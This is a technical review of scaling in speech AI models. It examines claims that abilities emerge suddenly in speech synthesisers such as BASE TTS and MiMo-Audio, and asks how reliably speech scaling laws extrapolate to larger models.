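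### Amazon's difficult sentences

A good reader lowers their voice when a story describes someone whispering beside a sleeping baby. A speech synthesiser can do this only if it takes account of what the text means. In *BASE TTS*, Łajszczak, Cámbara and colleagues (2024) tested this ability in three synthesisers of increasing size. Each uses a Transformer, trained from scratch, to predict speech units from text, and a separate decoder to turn the units into sound.

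The test has seven categories of 20 sentences each: questions, emotions, compound nouns, complex syntax, foreign words, unusual punctuation and paralinguistics (whispering and sounds such as "shh"). A linguist scored each reading from 1 to 3. For emotions, 1 meant no audible emotion, 2 meant too little, and 3 meant a suitable amount. Listeners also rated how natural the same sentences sounded in two voices, from 0 to 100.

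| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 150 million | 400 million | 980 million |
| Hours of speech | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Naturalness, male voice | 61.5 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Naturalness, female voice | 68.1 | 72.0 | 72.3 |

The small model's average from the linguist was below 1.25 for emotions, paralinguistics and foreign words, and it did not reach 1.75 in any category. The medium model scored at least 1.75 in all seven and came close to the maximum on compound nouns. The large model did slightly better again in the other six, but still averaged only about 2 for emotions and paralinguistics. Łajszczak and colleagues concluded that emergent abilities begin to appear at 10,000 hours and 400 million parameters. (Their abstract gives the figure as more than 500 million, although the medium model has 400 million.)

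The medium model had 2.7 times the parameters of the small one and ten times the audio, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. With only one model below the supposed threshold, it also can't show that performance was flat before it rose. Most of the gain came in the step from small to medium. If compute is roughly proportional to parameters times hours of audio, it grew 27-fold in that step and 25-fold in the next. A smooth curve that levels off would produce the same pattern.

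The three-point scale may have exaggerated the jump, since any emotion too faint for the linguist to hear scores 1. Listeners rated naturalness on a finer scale, and the small model was already more than halfway up it. But naturalness differs from suitable expression, so those ratings don't establish whether the jump was exaggerated.

At least one of the seven abilities depended on how the team prepared the text. Automatic transcripts contain few unusual punctuation marks, so the team replaced about half of the transcripts with the original texts, found online. This increased the number of parentheses about 200-fold, and the models no longer glitched often when they reached one.

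### Later synthesisers

In *Llasa*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) varied model size and data separately. They trained synthesisers with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same 250,000 hours of speech, and also trained the smallest on 80,000 and 160,000 hours. Using Amazon's seven categories and seven more for Chinese, they report consistent improvement from both larger models and more data. However, their smallest model is 2.5 times the size of Amazon's medium one, and all of them started from text models, so the experiment does not cover the range in which Amazon saw its jump.

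*Boosting Large Language Model for Speech Synthesis* (2024) does cover that range. For models trained from scratch, it reports word error rates of 4.94%, 4.33% and 4.17% at 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The first increase in size again helped most, but there was no sudden improvement. These figures measure whether the words are intelligible, not whether a model reads difficult sentences well.

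Models that choose their own words also improved gradually. When Chou made a speech-only model 2.5 times larger, the perplexity of its generated speech fell from 182 to 170. Training the smaller model on 4.5 times as much audio, with more updates, lowered it to 149. With text added to the training, perplexity stayed between 52 and 55 throughout. Inworld's *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) compares synthesisers with 1.6 and 8.8 billion parameters and finds that the difference in their similarity to the target voice reflects the difference in their training loss. Two sizes are too few to tell whether there is a threshold.

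The Amazon test has since become a standard benchmark. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (Manku, Tang and colleagues, 2025) expanded it to 1,645 cases in six categories and replaced the linguist with an audio language model as judge. On this benchmark, *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) reports a win rate of 82% for its system against OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts, and 92% for paralinguistics, one of the two categories that were hardest for Amazon's models. Gemini 3 Pro rewrote the test texts before the system read them aloud, which may account for part of these results.

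The benchmark is poorly suited to detecting emergence, despite its name, because a win rate depends on the rival as well as the system. If the judge can reliably hear small differences, a synthesiser that improves from slightly worse than the rival to slightly better will go from losing nearly every comparison to winning nearly every one. A small, steady improvement could therefore look like a sudden gain.

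### MiMo-Audio

*MiMo-Audio* (2025) makes a much stronger claim. It describes a model that Xiaomi trained on more than 100 million hours of audio, starting from MiMo-7B-Base, a 7-billion-parameter text model. A tokeniser converts each second of audio into 25 frames of eight tokens each. An encoder packs every four frames into one patch, so the language model processes only 6.25 patches per second of audio, alongside text tokens. A decoder turns the language model's output back into audio tokens.

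Training had two stages:

1. The first stage used 2.6 trillion tokens, of which 1.2 trillion were text, counting each patch as one token. It trained the encoder and the language model to understand speech. The loss covered only text, and the decoder was not yet involved.
2. The second stage used 5 trillion tokens, of which 2.6 trillion were text. It trained all three parts and added tasks with spoken output, including continuing a recording and reading text aloud. At 6.25 patches per second, its 2.4 trillion audio tokens amount to 107 million hours.

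Xiaomi then tested the model's in-context learning. One test used SpeechMMLU, an 8,549-question spoken version of MMLU, which is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model received five solved examples and a question, as text or speech, and had to answer aloud. For voice conversion, it received 16 pairs of recordings in which two people said the same words, and then had to repeat a new utterance by the first person in the second person's voice. For translation, it received 16 English sentences with spoken Chinese versions, and then a new English sentence to translate.

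Performance on both versions of SpeechMMLU, on voice conversion and on translation was negligible until about 0.7 trillion tokens of training. It then rose sharply, improved more slowly and levelled off. The report calls this a "phase transition" and a "GPT-3 moment" for speech, after the OpenAI text model that made learning from a few examples widely known. It argues that the curves rose together because the model was developing a speech ability that these tasks share. It attributes this to the quantity of audio and the use of tokens that preserve nearly all of the sound.

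These curves in *MiMo-Audio* plot performance against training tokens, from 0 to 2 trillion, for a single model, so they do not show how many parameters the abilities require. They also do not show that a model needs 0.7 trillion tokens. At that point in the second stage, the learning rate would still have been at about 95% of its peak, so a shorter run with its own schedule might well have done better.

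Other models of the same nominal size had very different abilities. The table shows the per cent accuracy on SpeechMMLU of four base models that the report lists at 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Text to text | Speech to text | Text to speech | Speech to speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Audio | 71.1 | 29.9 | 16.7 | 31.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 70.7 | 67.9 | 0.0 | 11.8 |
| Step-Audio2-mini | 74.1 | 67.8 | 63.4 | 51.8 |
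| MiMo-Audio | 72.5 | 69.5 | 71.5 | 69.1 |

### What else could produce the jump

The change of training stage is the most likely reason the scores start low. All four curves measure spoken output, which the first stage did not train. That stage lasted 2.6 trillion tokens, more than the horizontal axis covers, so the curves appear to begin with the second stage, when the decoder was new. An untrained decoder produces noise, so its scores would be near zero however capable the language model was.

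This doesn't explain why the low scores lasted so long. If the curves do begin there, 0.7 trillion tokens correspond to about 15 million hours of audio. Learning-rate warm-up doesn't explain it either, since it covered only the first 1% of the stage, or 0.05 trillion tokens.

The scoring of SpeechMMLU could have sharpened the rise. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing should score about 25%. A score near zero therefore means that the model was not giving usable answers, rather than that it lacked the knowledge. Kimi-Audio scored 70.7% when it answered text questions in writing and 0.0% when it answered them aloud. If a model knew 72% of the answers throughout its training, its score would rise from 1.4% when 2% of its spoken answers were intelligible to 71% when 98% were, without any gain in knowledge.

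All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the rise in the other two curves, because voice similarity and COMET, an automatic translation score, both give partial credit. But they too depend on the model producing recognisable speech, which could be the "shared competence" behind the simultaneous rise. The report describes a rise from a near-zero baseline, but the translation axis runs from 45 to 75, which makes the curve look steeper than it would on a full scale.

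The original text model probably supplied much of the ability. MiMo-7B-Base was trained on text before it processed any audio, and the finished model's spoken answers were almost as accurate as its written ones. When generating speech, the model alternates five text tokens with five patches of audio. Five text tokens cover about 1.5 seconds of English but five patches cover only 0.8 seconds, so the text runs ahead and can determine the content of the speech before the model generates the audio. A model trained on the same audio from random parameters would show how much of the jump depends on the earlier text training, but Xiaomi does not report one.

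The tasks may also be less new to the model than they seem. The report describes voice conversion as absent from the training data, and it lists neither voice conversion nor speech translation as a training task. But 100 million hours of podcasts, news and interviews must contain some interpreters, language lessons and impressions of famous voices. The model could have learned from these without anyone labelling them as examples.

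Plotting the loss on audio tokens along the same axis would help. If the loss fell steadily while the scores jumped, the model was improving all along. SODA, for example, was improving even while its score on written story endings stayed flat.

### A possible mechanism

A real change inside the network is still possible. Text models contain induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Earlier research found that these heads form during training at the same time as in-context learning sharply improves.

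Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, looked for such heads in SpiritLM, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta built by further training the text model Llama 2 on speech and text. They gave it written sentences paired with recordings, followed by a new sentence to read aloud. One pair was enough for the model to infer the task, even when the example sentence shared no words with the new one. A second pair helped further, but additional pairs made little difference.

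The researchers then switched off the 50 heads that did the most copying of speech tokens, and the ability disappeared. Switching off 50 random heads had little effect. Half of the 50 speech heads were also among the top 50 for text. Switching off only the other 25, which specialised in speech, did about as much damage as switching off all 50.

This suggests that Xiaomi's scores may have jumped when heads for speech formed in a text model that already had general copying heads. Pouw and colleagues examined only a finished model, so they can't say when its heads appeared. Measuring the heads in MiMo-Audio checkpoints from before and after 0.7 trillion tokens would test the idea.

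Their experiments also show that a model can learn a task from examples without copying everything in them. SpiritLM spoke faster or more slowly to match its examples, but hardly imitated their pitch range or loudness. It read less accurately when the examples were played at double speed.

### What models learn from examples

A model can also improve with examples by learning the form of the answer. In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested six audio models on transcription, recognising emotion and gender, and answering questions about sounds. They required answers in a set format, such as capital letters, and gradually removed the written instructions so that the models had to rely on examples.

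With full instructions, one example raised the share of Phi-4's answers in the right format from 60% to 99%, but examples hardly improved the content of the answers in any model. In two of the models, the team also gave each example recording another recording's label. This made transcription worse but did not harm formatting, and emotion recognition stayed about the same. When the team blocked attention to the labels, accuracy on emotion and gender fell almost to zero. Blocking attention to the example recordings usually did less harm.

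The examples that reduced transcription errors in Meng and colleagues' study came from the same speaker and had similar wording. Piao and colleagues used acted sentences from an unrelated collection, which were much less informative about the test recordings. Neither study tested spoken output, but Piao and colleagues' results show why a score that starts at zero needs a separate check on whether the answers had a usable form.

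*AudioICL-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether models can learn a rule that they could not already know. The benchmark changes the rules in every test, so a drum sound might mean "plus" in one and "times" in the next. The table gives the accuracy in per cent of Qwen3-Omni, the best of five models overall, on five of the nine tasks.

| Task | Guessing | No examples | Five examples |
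|---|---|---|---|
| Count drum sounds (1 to 8) | 12.5 | 0.3 | 68.3 |
| Sum with one operation given as a sound | 33.3 | 34.0 | 98.7 |
| Sum with two such operations | 11.1 | 1.3 | 10.0 |
| Length of a noise in whole seconds | 5.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Word in Morse code | near 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The 0.3% score for counting is far below the rate for guessing because, without examples, nothing in the input indicates that the answer should be a number. The Morse code score is zero partly because an answer counts only if the whole word is right. When the team asked for single letters, Qwen3-Omni got 11.5% right, three times the rate for guessing. At that rate, it would get a five-letter word right about once in 50,000 attempts, and the test includes only 300 attempts.

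A model that handles one operation correctly 98.7% of the time should handle two correctly about 97% of the time if the operations are independent. The measured accuracy was 10%. Scoring does not explain this gap, which points to a difficulty in learning two rules at once.

The benchmark paper cites research on text models in which the ability to recognise a familiar task stopped improving at a modest model size, while the ability to learn a new rule emerged only in larger models. The benchmark results can't show whether this is also true for audio. The average score on six tasks that involve recognising sounds was 15.6% for Qwen2-Audio, 35.9% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 58.5% for Qwen3-Omni. The first two models each have a nominal 7 billion parameters, so the score more than doubled without an increase in size, and Qwen3-Omni differs from them in design and training as well as size.

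None of these three 2026 studies compares different sizes within one model family.

### How to test for a threshold

A convincing experiment would train at least five or six sizes of one model on the same audio, including several below the suspected threshold. If the models start from text models, those would also need to come from one family, and the experiment would need to measure their text ability separately. It would also need to train each size several times from different random starts, which OWLS did not do.

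Researchers should use finely graded scores. For spoken questions, they could record the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer and the share of its answers that a speech recogniser can transcribe. For difficult sentences, listeners could use a scale of 0 to 100, instead of 1 to 3, to rate how well the emotion or emphasis suits the text.

Before training the largest models, the team would publish a prediction based on the smaller ones, with a margin of error. If the jump is a measurement effect, the graded scores should fall within that margin, and the apparent threshold should move when the team changes the pass mark. If the threshold is real, the graded scores should also depart from the prediction, at about the same model size in most runs.

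The cost would be modest for synthesisers of the sizes Amazon tested, since the largest has fewer than a billion parameters. Repeating Xiaomi's training at several sizes would cost far more, but Xiaomi could investigate the jump in its own model cheaply by applying graded scores to any checkpoints it saved around 0.7 trillion tokens.

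## How far can the fitted curves be extrapolated?

As of December 2026, no published test shows that a speech scaling law can forecast loss accurately across a large increase in compute. In the fullest test so far, on the SODA models, one fitted curve underestimated the loss and another overestimated it. A new model design can also make a curve obsolete. Apple's largest speech model reached a loss below the minimum that the team had estimated by fitting a curve to its earlier models.

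### How the main fits compare

The table lists the features that matter most for extrapolation. "Repeats" means training the same configuration again from a different random start.

| Study | Range | Runs | Repeats | Learning rate across sizes | Floor | Test on larger runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Droppo and Elibol | 170-fold in size and data | 21 | not reported | one schedule | yes | no |
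| Cuervo and Marxer | 5 × 10¹⁵ to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs | over 50 | not reported | one peak rate | for loss only | no |
| Chen and colleagues (OWLS) | 0.25 to 18 billion parameters | 7 | none | one rate and schedule | no | no |
| Manakul and colleagues (SODA) | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | 64 | none | set by a formula | in one of two fits | four models |
| Ramapuram and colleagues (Apple) | 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOPs | not stated | at least three starts each | tuned on a small model, then adjusted by rule | yes | unclear |

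Apple's fit is the best controlled of the three and SODA's is the best tested, while the OWLS curves have the weakest basis for extrapolation. The OWLS curves are fitted to seven points per language and have no floor term, and the models behind them were all trained with the same learning rate even though they differ in size by a factor of up to 72.

Papers on scaling laws often document their fits poorly. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws for text, images, speech and other data. Of these, 45 fitted a formula, but only 28 described how they fitted it and only 19 released their analysis code. The survey lists Droppo and Elibol's fitting method as unspecified, so outsiders cannot check how much their exponents depend on it.

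### How fitting choices change the exponents

To measure the effect of such choices, Li and colleagues trained text models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted the same formula in many ways. The best learning rate was 0.004 for their smallest models and 0.001 for their largest. Using one rate for every size, rather than the best rate for each, greatly changed the fitted law. The choice of learning rate could also affect the OWLS curves and Cuervo and Marxer's, but the survey did not test speech models, so its results cannot show by how much.

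The fitted optimum also depends on the range of the runs. When the survey team kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the optimum for very large budgets was below 18, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. Leaving out all models above about 100 million parameters caused another large shift.

Cuervo and Marxer's recommended ratio of units to parameters depends on extrapolation even at a model size that they trained. They fitted their loss formula only to runs without repeated recordings, and a single pass through their data gives the 823-million-parameter model about 13 units per parameter. Their formula puts the best ratio for a model of that size near 160.

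The fitting algorithm can add its own error. It starts from a guess at each constant and adjusts the constants until the fit stops improving, but several quite different sets of constants can each fit better than any similar set. On the survey team's own data, different starting guesses led to different laws. Fitting a straight line to logarithms requires no starting guesses, but it gives more weight to errors at small values.

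### SODA's two forecasts

Manakul and colleagues trained four final models with up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, about 40 times the compute of the largest run in their fits. They forecast these models' losses in two ways.

The first forecast was a power law with no loss floor, L = a·C^b, fitted to the best result at each of the seven compute budgets. All four models had a higher loss than this curve predicted. The team had expected this because it trained every model on 500 billion tokens, which was 940 times the optimal amount for the smallest model and 4.5 times the optimal amount for the largest.

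The second forecast used the formula with separate terms for parameters and data and a loss floor of 3.169. This formula accounts for the overtraining, but it erred in the other direction, predicting too high a loss for all four models. The table's predictions use the published constants and the nominal model sizes. The third column gives the lowest loss the formula predicts for the same compute, with the best split between parameters and data.

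| Model | Forecast loss | Lowest loss allowed | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | 3.80 | 3.37 | between the two |
| 600M | 3.42 | 3.31 | between the two |
| 1.7B | 3.31 | 3.27 | below both |
| 4B | 3.26 | 3.25 | below both |

The formula had fitted the 64 smaller runs closely, with an R² of 0.983, but its forecast for the final models was still wrong. Repeated data cannot explain the error. The final models processed each recording about four times, which should have made their losses higher than forecast, but they were lower.

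Manakul and colleagues suggest that either the exponents improve at larger scales or the true floor is below 3.169. A lower floor would also be consistent with the first forecast, because the true losses should then lie above a curve with no floor and below a curve with a floor of 3.169. Overtraining also raises the losses relative to the first curve, though by the team's own formula it adds only about 0.01 to the largest model's loss.

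The team separately tested whether loss predicts task scores, using straight lines drawn from one to the other. This test used the final models' measured losses, so it did not check whether compute predicts loss. The models did worse than the lines predicted on recognition, synthesis and consistency of sound, and better on the word, grammar and story tests.

Some of these errors were unavoidable with straight lines. A falling line for word error rate eventually goes below zero, so real error rates must end up above it. The line for HellaSwag, the story test, was too shallow because most of the scores it was fitted to were at chance. An S-shaped curve could follow both patterns, but its upper part would be a guess until some models had reached it.

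### Apple's test runs

Ramapuram and colleagues also held out some runs to test their fits. Their loss plot marks these runs separately, but the paper does not state how the team chose them or whether the held-out runs used more compute than the fitted ones. If they lie between the fitted runs, they test interpolation, which is much easier than extrapolation.

The loss fit has an average error below 5%, but an error of that size can still leave much uncertainty about how far the loss could fall. The best measured loss is 0.0061 and the fitted floor is 0.0055, a gap of 0.0006. Five percent of the best measured loss is 0.0003, about half of that gap.

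### Does the floor belong to the data?

In 2021, Droppo and Elibol found a loss floor of 0.306 for both an LSTM and a Transformer, and attributed it to the data because two such different networks shared it. However, both networks took the same spectrograms as input and predicted the same ten frames, so the shared floor could come from that set-up as easily as from the recordings.

Apple's 16-billion-parameter model changed much more than the network. The table compares it with the models in the scaling experiments.

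| | Scaling experiments | 16B model |
|---|---|---|
| Preceding speech supplied | 10 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Speech generated | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Extra input | none | features from Whisper's encoder |
| Training audio | 7 million hours, filtered for English | tens of millions of hours, unfiltered |
| Lowest loss | 0.0061 | 0.0047 |

The team did not train Whisper's encoder further. A small network compressed the 300 seconds of context into 4,096 vectors to keep the input manageable.

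The original law gives a loss of about 0.0057 for a model with 16 billion parameters trained on 30 million hours of audio. The law allows a total improvement of 0.0006 over the best earlier run, but the new model improved on that run by 0.0014, which is more than size alone should have produced.

Ramapuram and colleagues conclude that the floor depends on the model and the representation and is not a fundamental limit of the data. Their result refutes the idea that 0.0055 is the lowest loss any diffusion model of speech could reach. But they did not train the original design at the new scale, so the result does not show that this design could go below 0.0055. It also does not show which change was responsible for the lower loss.

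The two losses also measure performance on somewhat different tasks. Even a perfect model could predict speech better with five minutes of context than with ten seconds, since a speaker who has already mentioned a friend's name is likely to use it again. The diffusion model also denoises all the frames of a continuation together, so a longer continuation gives each noisy frame more neighbours to draw on. If the validation recordings changed along with the training data, that could also have shifted the loss.

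Whisper's features could have helped in a different way, because its encoder had already learned from transcribed speech which aspects of sound distinguish words. Whisper computes the features from the same recording, so they contain nothing about the preceding speech that the audio lacks. A perfect model would not need them, but a real network can still benefit. Because the encoder learned from transcripts, the 16B model is not strictly speech-only, although the team used the encoder only to extract features.

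"Irreducible loss" can therefore mean either the loss of a perfect model, given a particular input and target, or the loss that a family of real models approaches as the models are scaled up, which may be much higher. A fitted floor estimates only the second, and SODA's results suggest that even this estimate can be too high.

A better experiment would add the longer context, the Whisper features and the extra audio one at a time, with several model sizes for each. It would also need to score all the models on the same recordings.

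### General scaling laws

Two papers from 2026 propose laws meant to apply across many kinds of model, but only one of them tests speech. Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, ask how a law changes when the input changes. They propose

L = A/N^α + (B/D^β)·ρ^(−ν) + E + κ(1 − ρ)^μ

where ρ is the share of the useful information in the original input that survives. If a change to the input can be reversed exactly, ρ is 1 and the formula reduces to the usual one. If information is lost, ρ is below 1, so the model needs more data and its floor rises. With κ = 2 and μ = 1, for example, losing a tenth of the useful information would raise the floor by 0.2.

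For speech, the team trained wav2vec 2.0 models with about 4 to 91 million parameters to transcribe audio, using 10 to 500 hours of LibriSpeech. Reversible changes to the input did not change the exponents beyond the noise of the fit. Discarding information from the input raised the level at which the loss flattened. This effect was weaker than in text, perhaps because much of the detail in speech is irrelevant to the transcript.

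Han and colleagues also used their formula to forecast scaling curves for hospital records and images, but not for speech. Their speech experiment supports the idea that a floor depends on the input, but it doesn't test whether the formula can predict a new scaling law for speech.

The theory also assumes that the target stays the same. That holds for a recogniser, which produces the same transcript however the audio is encoded. In a speech language model, the units are both the input and the target, so new units change what the model predicts. When Cuervo and Marxer grouped their units into longer tokens, which loses no information, both fitted exponents fell from about 0.25 to about 0.15. The theory does not rule this out, but it is little help in forecasting the effect of better speech units.

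The other paper, *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026), contains no speech results. It presents a formula whose curve can bend several times and can rise again when a model overfits. On held-out results, this formula gave the best extrapolation for 61% of image tasks and 89% of language tasks, while the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues was best on none.

This flexibility would help in fitting the results for Meta's English recognisers, whose error rates rose with model size when data was scarce, but nine runs are far too few to determine so many constants.

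Caballero and colleagues also studied when a bend can be predicted, using a small artificial task in which a network shows no progress for the first few hundred training steps. Even with the noise removed, they could extrapolate past a bend only when some of the fitted points were close to it. A smooth curve from small speech models is therefore weak evidence that the curve will not bend at larger scales.

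### When will speech match text?

Any forecast of when speech models will match text models assumes a particular combination of speech units, training objective, data and tuning. Scaling studies measure the effect of scaling up one such combination, but researchers keep developing new ones. Speech models could therefore match text models at a different time than forecast, even if the forecast is accurate for the combination it assumes.

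Recent work on speech units shows how much extrapolations depend on the fitted exponent. Halving the error on language tests would take about 34 million times as much audio at the exponent fitted to models using the original SpidR units, and about 100,000 times as much at GSLM2's exponent. Both figures assume that model size grows with the data, as it did in the experiments.

Ramapuram and colleagues argue that, with current compute and speech data, scaling speech-only models further is impractical unless someone finds a new speech representation or modelling approach. They suggest combining speech with text instead. They base this judgement on the 16B model's lack of long-form coherence rather than on their scaling law, which does not measure coherence.

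GSLM2 largely supports them. It is the kind of new representation they call for, and it narrowed the gap with text far more than any realistic amount of extra audio could have with the older units. But even GSLM2 would need an estimated 100 times as much audio to match the text model, so closing the gap through scale alone remains impractical.

Scaling is still useful even if it doesn't reach that goal. GSLM2's average error on the language tests kept falling up to 6 million hours, and a speech model can be useful for unwritten languages without matching a text model in English. For those languages, though, the shortage of recordings will probably limit scaling long before the cost of compute does.
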